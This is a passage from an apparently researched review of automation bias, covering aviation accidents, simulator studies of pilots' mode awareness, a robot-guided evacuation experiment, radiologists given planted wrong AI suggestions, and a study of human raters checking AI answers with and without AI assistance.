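Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots noticed the original fault almost at once, but they had less than five minutes to find their error, compared with a day and a half for the Royal Majesty's officers. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, reconstructs the flight from recorders that search teams raised from the seabed almost two years after the crash.

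The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the co-pilot who was not flying said, "we've lost the speeds". The left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and about a minute after the disconnection all three displayed speeds agreed.

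By then the aircraft was also in danger because the co-pilot at the controls had raised the nose as soon as he took over, and it was climbing and losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, and the co-pilot lowered the nose for a while. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began, and it lasted 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the co-pilot kept raising it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell, at more than 10,000 feet per minute for much of the descent.

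The BEA found that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it and never diagnosed the stall. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the 2008–2009 training season.

The stall warning was loud but partly misleading. It stopped when the angle between the wings and the air exceeded 40 degrees and the recorded speeds became invalid, even though the aircraft was by then deep in the stall. When the co-pilot later pushed the nose down, the angle decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again. A pilot who judged only by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was making things worse. The captain returned just before the warning stopped, so he had the clearest evidence of what was wrong for only seconds. The cockpit had no display of the angle itself.

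The crew also had instructions from the flight director, a pair of crossbars on the main display that show a pilot where to point the aircraft without giving a reason. The bars disappeared after the airspeed readings failed, and the crew did not switch the flight director off. The bars then came back with commands to raise the nose when the pilots needed to lower it.

The investigators established what the co-pilot did with the controls and reconstructed what the flight director bars had shown, but they could not establish that he was following the bars, because the recorders did not capture where he was looking. The BEA thought it possible that the bars had led the crew to believe their actions were right. However, the bars can't explain his first pull on the controls, because he made it as soon as the autopilot disconnected, before the bars had disappeared and reappeared.

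In the A330's normal control mode, computers stop the aircraft from stalling even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. After the airspeed failure, the aircraft switched to "alternate law", in which the same pull can cause a stall. The co-pilot who was not flying read out the new mode within seconds, so at least one pilot had noticed the change. We can only infer whether either of them understood what it meant for the way they were flying.

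### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew receives an order to climb and the other to descend.

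An air traffic controller noticed late that the two aircraft were on converging paths and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction immediately. One pilot said that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the commander replied that the controller was sending them down. They followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and the aircraft collided as both descended.

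The controller's order would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, so it was not obviously wrong when he gave it. It became wrong when the Boeing began to descend. He didn't know about the TCAS orders, which the system did not send to his screen, and he repeated his instruction.

The Tupolev's crew could easily notice that the orders conflicted, but they had no good way to decide between them, since neither came with a reason. TCAS told them to climb because the Boeing had received an order to descend, and a crew who knew and remembered this would have had strong grounds for obeying TCAS. German investigators reported in 2004 that the rules on such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Tupolev's operating manual gave priority to the controller. International rules now tell pilots to follow TCAS.

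At Überlingen, the automated instruction was right and the crew departed from it, so not every such accident is caused by over-reliance on automation. A researcher who counted only commission errors would miss this one.

### Satellite navigation on the road

Police forces and road safety agencies keep no equivalent record of drivers misdirected by navigation devices. For *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) built one from newspapers, a method that public health researchers use for rare events without an official dataset. They searched the news database LexisNexis for English-language stories published since 2010, refining their keywords as they went, and found 408 relevant articles. After removing opinion columns and duplicate accounts, they had 158 incidents, in which 52 people died.

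Two members of the team, both trained in geography and computer science, classified the incidents. They tested their categories on 40 articles that both had read, and they agreed well on the technological cause (Cohen's kappa was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some stories lacked enough detail to identify a cause, and the published counts add up to 120.

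| Technological cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong attributes of a road | 64 |
| Unclear spoken or visual guidance | 18 |
| Unclear or unsuitable route preference | 18 |
| Wrong choice between similar place names | 8 |
| Wrong coordinates for a place | 7 |
| Missing or wrong roads or other objects | 5 |

An attribute is a fact about a road, such as its surface or the height of a bridge over it. Of the 64 incidents in the top row, physical characteristics such as width and surface account for 30, and clearance heights for 17. The paper's headline figure is that missing road characteristics contributed to over 24% of incidents. This appears to be those 30 as a share of the incidents with a known cause. They make up 19% of all 158 incidents.

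Lin and colleagues do not report how many of the people were driving for work. They found that lorries were especially prone to incidents involving missing or wrong attributes, and most lorry drivers are presumably at work, but many of the other examples are tourists and families. Of the drivers whose origin the coders could identify, 78% were outside their home area, so they had worse cues than a delivery driver has on a familiar round.

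These categories describe what was wrong with the device or its data but don't show what the driver noticed. Some individual stories give more detail. One driver who ended up in a swamp said that she didn't know the area, so she "just thought it was okay". A family stranded for four days on a muddy road in Australia had thought the route was a short cut. Both had an explanation for a road that looked wrong. Local knowledge would have made those explanations less plausible.

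In other cases the display may have hidden the error. Navigation devices correct small GPS inaccuracies by moving the driver's position onto the nearest road on the map. Lin and colleagues think this correction probably contributed to three incidents in which people drove along railway tracks beside a road, and to a few in which people drove on the wrong side of a divided road. All of these happened in the evening, when visibility was poor. A driver on the tracks would have seen a map showing the car on the road, much as the Royal Majesty's officers saw a display showing their ship in the shipping lane.

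### Four ways to miss a cue

Some cues in these accidents were absent, some were faint, and others were obvious but people explained them away. In some cases a second source plainly contradicted the first. The table sorts the clearest examples.

| | Royal Majesty | Air France 447 | Überlingen | Road navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Autopilot alarm, depth alarm | Any display of the wings' angle to the air | Any display of the order to the other aircraft | Any gap between car and road on the map |
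| Present but faint | "DR", "SOL", the one-second chirp | Perhaps the change to alternate law | | Railway tracks in the dark |
| Seen but explained away | Missing BB buoy | Perhaps the stall warning | | Swamp road, muddy "short cut" |
| Contradicted by a second source | Loran-C, red lights | The colleague's calls to descend | TCAS against the controller | Height signs on low bridges |

Several of these placements are judgement calls. The second officer of the Royal Majesty gave a reason for disregarding the missing buoy, which is evidence that he explained it away. He acknowledged the lookouts' reports of red lights, but the NTSB records no reason for his inaction, and he may have given them no thought. The stall warning is even harder to place, because the Air France pilots may have dismissed it as false or been too overloaded to take it in.

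The right remedy depends on why a warning sign failed to prevent the accident. The NTSB recommended an alarm that sounds until someone switches it off, which would have made the GPS failure hard to miss. Such an alarm would not have helped the Tupolev's crew, who had heard both orders and needed a rule for choosing between them. When people explain a cue away, they may explain away a louder version too. The second officer needed an easy way to test his explanation, and he could have used Loran-C.

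A second source helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. The Royal Majesty appeared to have three checks on its GPS, but the paper chart and console map repeated the GPS output, and the autopilot alarm used the same inputs. Packers could easily make the same mistake by checking a box number on the screen against a label printed from the same software.

### Selection and hindsight

Accident reports can't show how often workers detect errors, because an accident of this kind happens only when nobody corrects the error in time. If ten ships run aground after losing their GPS signal, there will be ten reports of crews who missed the signs, whether 1,000 ships lost the signal and 99% of crews noticed the loss in time, or 20 ships lost it and half the crews did.

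The Royal Majesty's officers had often noticed when the GPS was unreliable, and had switched the autopilot to another mode until the signal recovered. These catches appear in the NTSB report only because the ship later ran aground, and nobody had counted them. The Strasbourg investigators estimated how often crews missed a similar error, but only from reported incidents.

News reports also leave out drivers who catch the error, such as one who sees a low bridge and stops. Lin and colleagues warn that newspapers may over-report fatal incidents, which would make navigation errors look deadlier than they are. Some fatal incidents may also be missed, because when a driver dies alone, there may be nobody to say that the device played a part. The 28% of reported incidents that were fatal therefore can't be taken as an estimate of how often such errors kill.

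Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. An investigator knows where the ship was and can work backwards to everything that pointed there, whereas the officer on watch had to pick out those signs from everything else he saw and heard that evening. The NTSB report lists the yellow light that the lookout reported at 20:30 among the things the second officer failed to act on. But the console showed the ship halfway between two buoys in the Boston lanes, both with flashing yellow lights, so a yellow light to port was roughly what he should have expected. The high red lights were much better evidence that the ship was off course, because they came from radio towers on Nantucket that ships in the lanes can't normally see.

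The NTSB judged that the second officer could reasonably have ignored the fishing boats' calls, partly because the position they gave was about 17 miles from where he thought he was. The calls were important because he was wrong about the ship's position, but that same mistake made them seem irrelevant to him. Most of the fishermen's conversation was in Portuguese, including when they said plainly that the ship was in the wrong place.

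Reports also depend on what survivors choose to say. The Royal Majesty's officers testified about their own checks after an expensive accident, and the chief officer's account of Loran-C is hard to reconcile with the ship's drift. Nobody survived Air France 447, so investigators could not interview the crew. To learn how often people catch an error, and what they were looking at when they missed one, researchers have to create the error themselves and watch, as they have done with pilots in simulators.

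## Simulator studies of pilots and process operators

A researcher who plants an error in a simulator knows exactly when it began and what every display showed. She can present the same error to 20 people, count how many catch it and question those who miss it. But people in a simulator know that nobody can get hurt, and they usually expect something to go wrong.

### Sarter and Woods's cockpit studies

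In a "glass cockpit", screens replace most of the dials and a flight management system can fly nearly the whole route. Pilots type the route and its altitude limits on a keyboard, or set a heading, speed or altitude on a panel of knobs. The system has many modes for following these targets, and short labels on the main display name the modes in use. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well pilots understood and kept track of this system.

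The researchers first collected common problems by surveying airline pilots and watching pilots in training. They wrote a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which those problems were bound to come up. Twenty airline pilots volunteered to fly it in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen already flew the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, while the other six were finishing their training for it. Each pilot flew with an instructor, who played both the other pilot and the air traffic controller. The researchers recorded what the pilots did and asked them questions in the quieter parts of the flight.

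Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks, such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse on less common tasks.

| Task or question | Pilots who succeeded, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle when aborting a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Name both main mode labels that appear during takeoff | 5 |
| Say at what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 |
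| Name all three ways of leaving the approach mode | 3 |

The aborted takeoff produced the most alarming result. Pilots normally abort by pulling the throttles back, reversing the engines' thrust and braking. But below 64 knots the automatic throttle is still set to reach takeoff power, and it will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen pilots didn't disconnect it. Three of them realised their mistake as soon as the researchers asked about it, so they had the knowledge but didn't use it when they needed it. Of the four who did disconnect it, one thought he was just following standard procedure and didn't know what would happen if he left it connected.

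The approach mode steers the aircraft down to the runway. If a controller suddenly orders a turn away from other traffic, the pilot has to get out of this mode at once. Seven of the 20 pilots knew no way to do it. Another seven named at least one method that would work and at least one that wouldn't, and a pilot avoiding a collision may not have time to try both.

These figures come largely from pilots' answers to questions, so they may understate how well the pilots would perform in flight. Some of those who forgot the automatic throttle argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who didn't expect the levers to move would be ready to hold them.

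One test measured what pilots noticed rather than what they could recite. When the aircraft was at about 3,000 feet, the researchers cut off the glideslope, the radio beam an aircraft follows down to the runway. The glideslope pointer and the flight director bars disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though the researchers did not time them exactly. A vanishing pointer is a poor cue because people find it hard to notice that something has gone missing.

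Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six pilots in training forgot at least once to switch on the mode that would follow a new target they had set, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Experience did not remove the gaps in knowledge, partly because the experienced pilots could work around them. Near the ground, for example, nearly all of them used the knobs rather than the keyboard for a task that either could do. This was sensible, because the knobs are quicker and need less attention, but pilots who stick to a few familiar methods seldom find out what they don't know about the others. One pilot told the researchers they had been unaware of a gap in their own knowledge.

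### Mode changes without a recent command

A simple machine changes mode only when its user does something, so users can know the mode by remembering the last button they pressed. A flight management system also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a target, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits, so pilots who remember their last command may still not know what the system is doing.

Suppose a pilot selects vertical-speed mode and sets a very steep climb rate. The aircraft follows the command and loses airspeed. Before it becomes dangerously slow, the system switches to another mode, which holds airspeed instead of the chosen climb rate. A label changes on the display, but the pilot has touched nothing and has no particular reason to look at it. When Sarter and Woods asked what would happen if a pilot set too steep a climb, none of the six pilots in training knew, and five of the 14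 experienced pilots didn't know either.

A pilot can therefore stay ahead of the system only by predicting such changes or watching for them. Sarter and Woods call this mode awareness, the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. It requires more than reading the current label correctly, because a pilot who can read "vertical speed" but doesn't know when the system will leave that mode will still be surprised when it does.

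The same control can also have different effects at different times. Sarter and Woods cite the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, in which the pilot put the aircraft into open descent mode without realising it. In that mode, the engines idle and the system ignores the altitude limits in the programmed route. A pilot can select it by choosing a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob, but pulling the speed knob also selects it if the aircraft is in a certain other mode. The aircraft lost height too fast and came down short of the runway.

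Weak feedback makes these problems harder to learn from. A pilot may enter an altitude during the cruise and see its effect only when the descent is due to begin. By then he has done many other things and can't easily tell which action caused the surprise. If he never works it out, he keeps his mistaken idea of the system, which also makes the labels harder to interpret.

Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, ran full simulated flights on the newer A320, then one of the most automated airliners, and again found mode errors and surprises. Pilots also had more opportunities than in older aircraft to intervene late or not at all, possibly because the A320's systems did more on their own and were more tightly linked. Woods and Sarter found similar patterns among physicians using computer-based systems in critical care.

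### Looking without understanding

A pilot who misses a mode change may not have looked at the label, or may have looked without understanding it. A study by Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, published in 2007, used eye tracking to tell these apart. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, ten captains and ten first officers, made a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and tested their knowledge of the automation afterwards.

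During the cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into the wrong version of its vertical navigation mode. The right version, which the display labelled "VNAV PTH", would start the descent at the planned point. The wrong one, "VNAV ALT", would keep the aircraft at its current altitude. Both hold the aircraft level during the cruise, so the pilots could not detect the error from the aircraft's movement. They had to read the label and know what it meant for the descent.

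Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, report what happened.

| What the pilot did | Pilots, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Made sure the right mode was on before the descent | 4 |
| Looked at the wrong label and did nothing about it | 9 |
| Did not look at the label and did nothing about it | 7 |

A more conspicuous label might have helped the seven pilots who didn't look. The nine who did would have needed designers to make the label's meaning clearer or airlines to teach it better. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and couldn't explain it. With only 20 pilots, the shares are very uncertain. Four out of 20 is 20%, but the true rate among similar pilots could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

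Over the whole flight, the pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was actually on, and often missed changes the system made by itself. Their focus made some sense, because speed and altitude show whether the aircraft is safe now and usually reveal a wrong mode eventually. But the labels matter most before the aircraft starts to do the wrong thing, when the pilot could correct the error most easily.

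The researchers also altered some labels to see whether pilots would notice. Those results are harder to interpret than the missed descent. If a pilot sees an odd label but the aircraft is flying exactly as he wants, he might reasonably decide that the label doesn't matter.

Eye tracking cannot show whether a person took in what he looked at. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot may be looking at a display while he listens to a complicated radio message or thinks about his holiday. He may also fail to see something unexpected in plain view. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the people closely following one part of the action in a video failed to notice events such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through. Eye tracking can also miss things a person did notice, because people pick up some changes from the corner of the eye.

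Mumaw and Billman consider a pilot's actions the best evidence of awareness. A pilot who corrects the mode at the right time almost certainly noticed and understood the problem. If the pilot does nothing, researchers can't tell from this at which step the pilot failed, so Mumaw and Billman suggest adding other measures. Researchers can ask pilots to say aloud what they notice, hide the displays briefly and ask for the current speed, or test afterwards whether pilots know what each mode does. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that pilots using automated cockpits have sometimes been unable to tell researchers even where they were.

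One airline pilot might catch what the other misses, but how much this helps depends on when and where each pilot looks. Suppose each pilot misses half of all mode changes, and the crew misses a change only when neither pilot notices it. The crew will miss a quarter of the changes if the pilots' misses are independent, but half if the pilots always look at the same things at the same moments. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews and suggests that what investigators call inadequate monitoring may be two pilots monitoring in parallel. If so, getting the pilots to look at different things would help more than telling each of them to look harder.

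Researchers have not established what good monitoring consists of. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reviewed the research for the US aviation regulator and held focus groups with 12 aviation professionals. She concluded that data on how pilots divide their attention are still limited, and that official guidance tends to describe the desired result without explaining how to achieve it. Investigators who blame a crew for poor monitoring often have no record of how well crews monitor on flights that end safely.

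### Experience and understanding

The pilots who overlooked the wrong mode flew the 747-400 for a living, so cockpit experience evidently doesn't teach pilots everything about the automation. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe examined this directly in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, using a questionnaire instead of a simulator. They described situations in which automation that was working properly had surprised a pilot, and asked airline pilots to give as many explanations as they could. They analysed replies from 178 pilots, all of whom considered a failure to turn after takeoff. Half considered each of the other situations.

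| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| Overshot the approach course after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Climbed past a new target altitude without levelling off | 49% |
| Failed to turn immediately after takeoff | 48% |
| Failed to join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| Missed an altitude limit during a programmed descent | 21% |

The pilots did best when the automation had a problem that also occurs in manual flight. A pilot flying by hand will also overshoot a course after approaching it too fast and at too sharp an angle. The failure to level off has no equivalent in manual flight. It occurred because the system had already begun to capture the old altitude when the pilot entered a new one, and in that mode it did not respond to the new target. The two hardest cases depended on calculations that the flight management computer does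 not show.

Rank, years of flying and flight hours did not predict how well pilots explained these events. Captains did no better than first officers, although they had flown an average of 10,854 hours and the first officers 2,418. But pilots who rated the flight management system as more predictable gave better explanations overall. Pilots explained the missed altitude limit better if they considered the system both more predictable and more complex.

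Pilots probably call the system predictable largely because they understand it, since a pilot who knows the rules can predict what the system will do. The result therefore doesn't mean that an airline could improve its pilots' understanding by persuading them that the system is predictable. The combination with complexity also makes sense, because a pilot who believes the descent calculation is simple probably doesn't know what goes into it.

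Explaining a surprise at a desk is also much easier than detecting one in flight. The pilots knew from the questionnaire that something unexpected had happened, and they had time to think. Those who failed even then would probably have struggled in the air, but those who succeeded might still have missed the problem while busy with something else.

### Failures that the autopilot hides

Automation can also remove a cue by compensating for a fault. In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power at 41,000 feet. The crew knew about the engine, but the autopilot countered the resulting roll, so they had few signs of how close the aircraft was to going out of control. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled onto its back and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

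van den Eijkel (2023), in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*, tested whether pilots detect such failures later with the autopilot on. Twenty airline pilots faced an engine failure and a build-up of ice, both when flying by hand and when using the autopilot. Their detection times for the engine failure did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and the difference for ice was only marginally significant. A pilot flying by hand can feel that the aircraft needs more and more correction, while a pilot using the autopilot loses that cue but has more attention to spare for the instruments. These effects may roughly cancel out.

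The clearer finding was that pilots who rested their hands on the controls detected the hazards significantly faster, presumably because they could feel the autopilot's corrections. However, these pilots did so out of habit, and careful pilots may be more likely to have that habit. To find out how much the touch itself helps, an experimenter would have to tell a random half of the pilots to keep their hands on the controls.

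### The false engine fire

In most of these studies, the pilot had told the system what to do and had to work out what it was doing. In a study published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues instead gave airline pilots a wrong prompt. During a simulated flight, a message reported an engine fire while the other engine indications remained normal, so a pilot who checked them had good evidence against the message. Pilots nevertheless shut down the healthy engine, a commission error.

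The study also tested for omission errors. In these events the automation failed to do something, such as load a new altitude correctly, and no message alerted the pilots. Pilots missed such failures even though their displays showed the wrong values. Researchers have found both kinds of error in two-person crews as well as in pilots flying alone.

A pilot who shuts down the engine may still have seen the contrary evidence. If leaving a burning engine running does 100 times as much harm as shutting down a healthy one, a pilot should shut the engine down whenever he thinks the chance of a fire is above about 1%. Normal readings might greatly reduce his estimate but leave it above 1%, so he could weigh the evidence correctly and still follow a wrong prompt.

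But playing safe doesn't explain why some pilots later remembered other signs of a fire that had never appeared. A pilot who had seen the normal readings and decided to play safe should have remembered them as normal. The false memories suggest that some pilots took the message as proof of a fire, then filled in the other signs that usually accompany one. The study can't show whether they believed they saw those signs at the time or added them only when the researchers asked them to describe their decisions.

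A sincere account of having checked is weak evidence that the person did check. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty gave an implausible account of comparing two position receivers. He may have been protecting himself, or he may have sincerely remembered a routine check that he hadn't made that evening.

Mosier and colleagues tried to reduce errors by making some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of which group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots may already have been more conscientious, so an airline can't count on reducing errors by telling all its pilots they will be held accountable.

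Like pilots, student volunteers in experiments by Skitka and colleagues followed false prompts. They made errors on about 65% of them, although their instruments contradicted the prompts, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). New pilots learn always to trust their instruments and now also to "trust the computer", according to the same article. These rules conflict when the computer reports a fire and the instruments do not.

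### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated plant

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) designed their experiments to find out how many people follow a wrong prompt because they never check it, which the false fire message does not show. They trained engineering students to run a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Like operators in a process plant, the students kept values such as pressure within limits and repaired faults. An automated aid told them which fault had occurred. After a series of correct diagnoses, it gave a wrong one.

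The students could check a diagnosis by opening other displays, such as tank levels and flow rates. Each fault had its own pattern of readings, so the researchers knew which displays a student had to open to confirm or reject the diagnosis. The software recorded which displays each student opened. Some students accepted a wrong diagnosis without opening all the displays needed to check it, while others opened them all and still followed the aid despite the contradictory readings.

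Manzey and colleagues suggest two explanations for why students who checked still made errors. A student may have noticed the contradiction and discounted it, perhaps because he thought the aid was more likely to be right or that one reading was faulty. Or he may have looked at the readings without taking them in, because he had already accepted the diagnosis and was checking only as a formality. The record of opened displays is the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence to distinguish them, such as what the student remembers of the readings. Such memories need to be interpreted cautiously, as the pilots with the false fire message showed.

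Suppose a warehouse finds that packers accept wrong box numbers from a screen. If the packers aren't measuring the goods, the manager could give them more time or make measuring easier. If they measure the goods, see that they are too big for the box and trust the screen anyway, the packers need to know how often the screen is wrong. If they run the tape along the goods without taking in the number, requiring them to measure would only produce more checks of the same kind. It might be better to have them write down the measurement before the screen shows the box number, so that they form their own view first.

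One experiment compared aids that only diagnosed the fault with aids that also proposed a repair or carried it out. Students over-relied on every kind of aid, so leaving the repair to them was not enough to make them check the diagnosis. The other experiment varied the students' earlier experience with the aid. Seeing it fail changed their behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. Trainers could therefore include planned failures in practice sessions, though the experiment doesn't establish how long the extra caution would last if the aid then worked reliably for months.

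These students had little in common with a plant operator who has spent 15 years learning how the equipment normally behaves. Such an operator might recognise a contradictory reading at once, but might also be more used to accepting the aid's diagnosis, so it isn't obvious which group would do better.

### Pilots who expect a failure

Airline pilots use simulators mainly for training and tests, and they know that an hour there is rarely uneventful. This should make them more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary flight. Signal detection theory suggests how large the effect could be. The packer with the better cues (a d′ of 2) caught 38 of 50 errors when she expected one instruction in 20 to be wrong. With the same cues, she would catch about 5 of the 50 if she expected only one in 1,000 to be wrong.

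Pilots in service are therefore likely to miss an error that many pilots miss in a simulator, but a high detection rate in a simulator is much weaker evidence that pilots in service would catch the error. Other differences may make pilots miss more errors in a simulator than they would in service. In the studies by Sarter and her colleagues, the second pilot was part of the experiment, whereas in service a colleague might have pointed out the problem. Some pilots may also have taken less care than usual because no passengers were on board.

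Researchers also choose which failures to simulate. Sarter and Woods picked problems that pilots were already known to have. This is a sensible way to study why those problems occur, but the resulting failure rates don't apply to automation errors in general.

Samples are small because few pilots are available and each needs an hour or more in an expensive simulator. With six pilots in a group, one person changes the result by 17 percentage points. The studies agree that professionals miss important mode changes, sometimes even while looking directly at the evidence, so that finding is reasonably secure, but the exact rates are not.

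The false fire message also has no matching trial in which the engine was really burning and the other indications agreed. Without one, a researcher can count how many pilots followed a wrong prompt but can't measure how well they distinguished wrong prompts from right ones. Measuring that requires giving the same people enough right and wrong instructions to compare how often they follow each.

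## Experiments that plant wrong AI advice

To measure how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, researchers need cases whose answers they already know. They give participants right advice on some cases and wrong advice on others, without saying which is which. In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues planted errors this way in a language model's advice to physicians. A 2023 study gave clinicians advice from a biased AI.

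A participant who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice might have given the same answer alone, so it is hard to count the errors that the advice caused. One solution is to compare participants who get the advice with others who get none. Another is to have participants answer first, then show them the advice and see whether they switch. But people who answer first have a view to defend, whereas a packer who reads the box number before looking at the goods does not. Experiments that ask for an answer first may therefore overstate how well people catch errors at work.

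### The evacuation robot

An early experiment used a robot guide instead of advice on a screen. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, by Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016), tested whether people who had seen how a robot behaved in an ordinary task would follow it in what seemed to be a fire. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the robot first guided each participant to a conference room. For several participants it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Once a participant was in the room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway outside and set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot, now brightly lit, was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the participant had used to come in was marked with exit signs.

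Robinette had expected people to ignore a robot that had already guided them badly. But he told R&D World that only three of the 42 participants left by the marked exit, though the other 39 didn't necessarily all follow the robot. According to an account quoted in iDigHardware's *Should you trust a robot in an emergency* (2016), participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

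The people who went to the back exit may not have made a mistake. The hallway they had come through was full of smoke, and the robot was labeled "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT", so they might reasonably have thought it was directing them to a safer way out. The robot's earlier breakdown was also weak evidence about exits, because a robot with a faulty motor may still have a good map of the building. The people who headed for the blocked room are harder to defend, because they could see what was wrong with the instruction.

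Later work suggests that people readily follow such robots when they have little other guidance. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning in an experiment with 112 people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. In a real evacuation, the movement of other people may compete with the robot's guidance. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues simulated an evacuation in which an animated crowd went a different way from the one the robot indicated. Participants were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions.

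### Radiologists given wrong ratings

Professionals have better cues than a visitor in an unfamiliar building. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

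| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Discrimination, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −0.5 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 6.1 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 27.8 points |

The last column is calculated from the other two. When the suggestion is right, giving the correct rating is the same as following it, so inexperienced readers followed 79.7% of right suggestions. When the suggestion is wrong, an incorrect rating comes from either following it or making another mistake, so they followed at most 80.2% of wrong suggestions. If they made no other mistakes, they followed right and wrong suggestions at almost the same rate.

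Very experienced radiologists rejected many more wrong suggestions than less experienced radiologists did, without rejecting more of the right ones. A greater willingness to reject suggestions couldn't alone explain this, so they probably saw more in the images. But when the suggestion was wrong, they still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly.

The comparison doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated those 12 mammograms with no suggestion. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans, once with AI findings and once without. Some findings were false positives, in which the AI marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as a suspected aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false positives unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI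 and in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in each condition.

Both studies found that experience helps, but their results differ on whether it can protect readers completely. The aneurysm study had only 30 readings in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers. The studies also differed in how difficult the task was and in what readers had seen the AI do beforehand.

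### Corrections lost with assistance

Researchers can also let an AI make its own mistakes, if they know the right answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, detecting deception by a language model and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes.

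Three raters answered each question without help, and the researchers took the most common answer. They repeated this with two kinds of assistance. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet model offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short explanation. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the raters.

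Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without assistance to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But these averages combine a large gain with a large loss. The table restates the results per 1,000 questions and counts the AI as wrong on a question if the same model answered it incorrectly when working alone.

| Per 1,000 questions | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
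|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got wrong | 347 | 366 |
| Of these, people got right without assistance | 127 | 132 |
| Of these, people got right with assistance | 71 | 80 |
| Change on questions the AI got right | +48 | +73 |
| Overall change | −8 | +21 |

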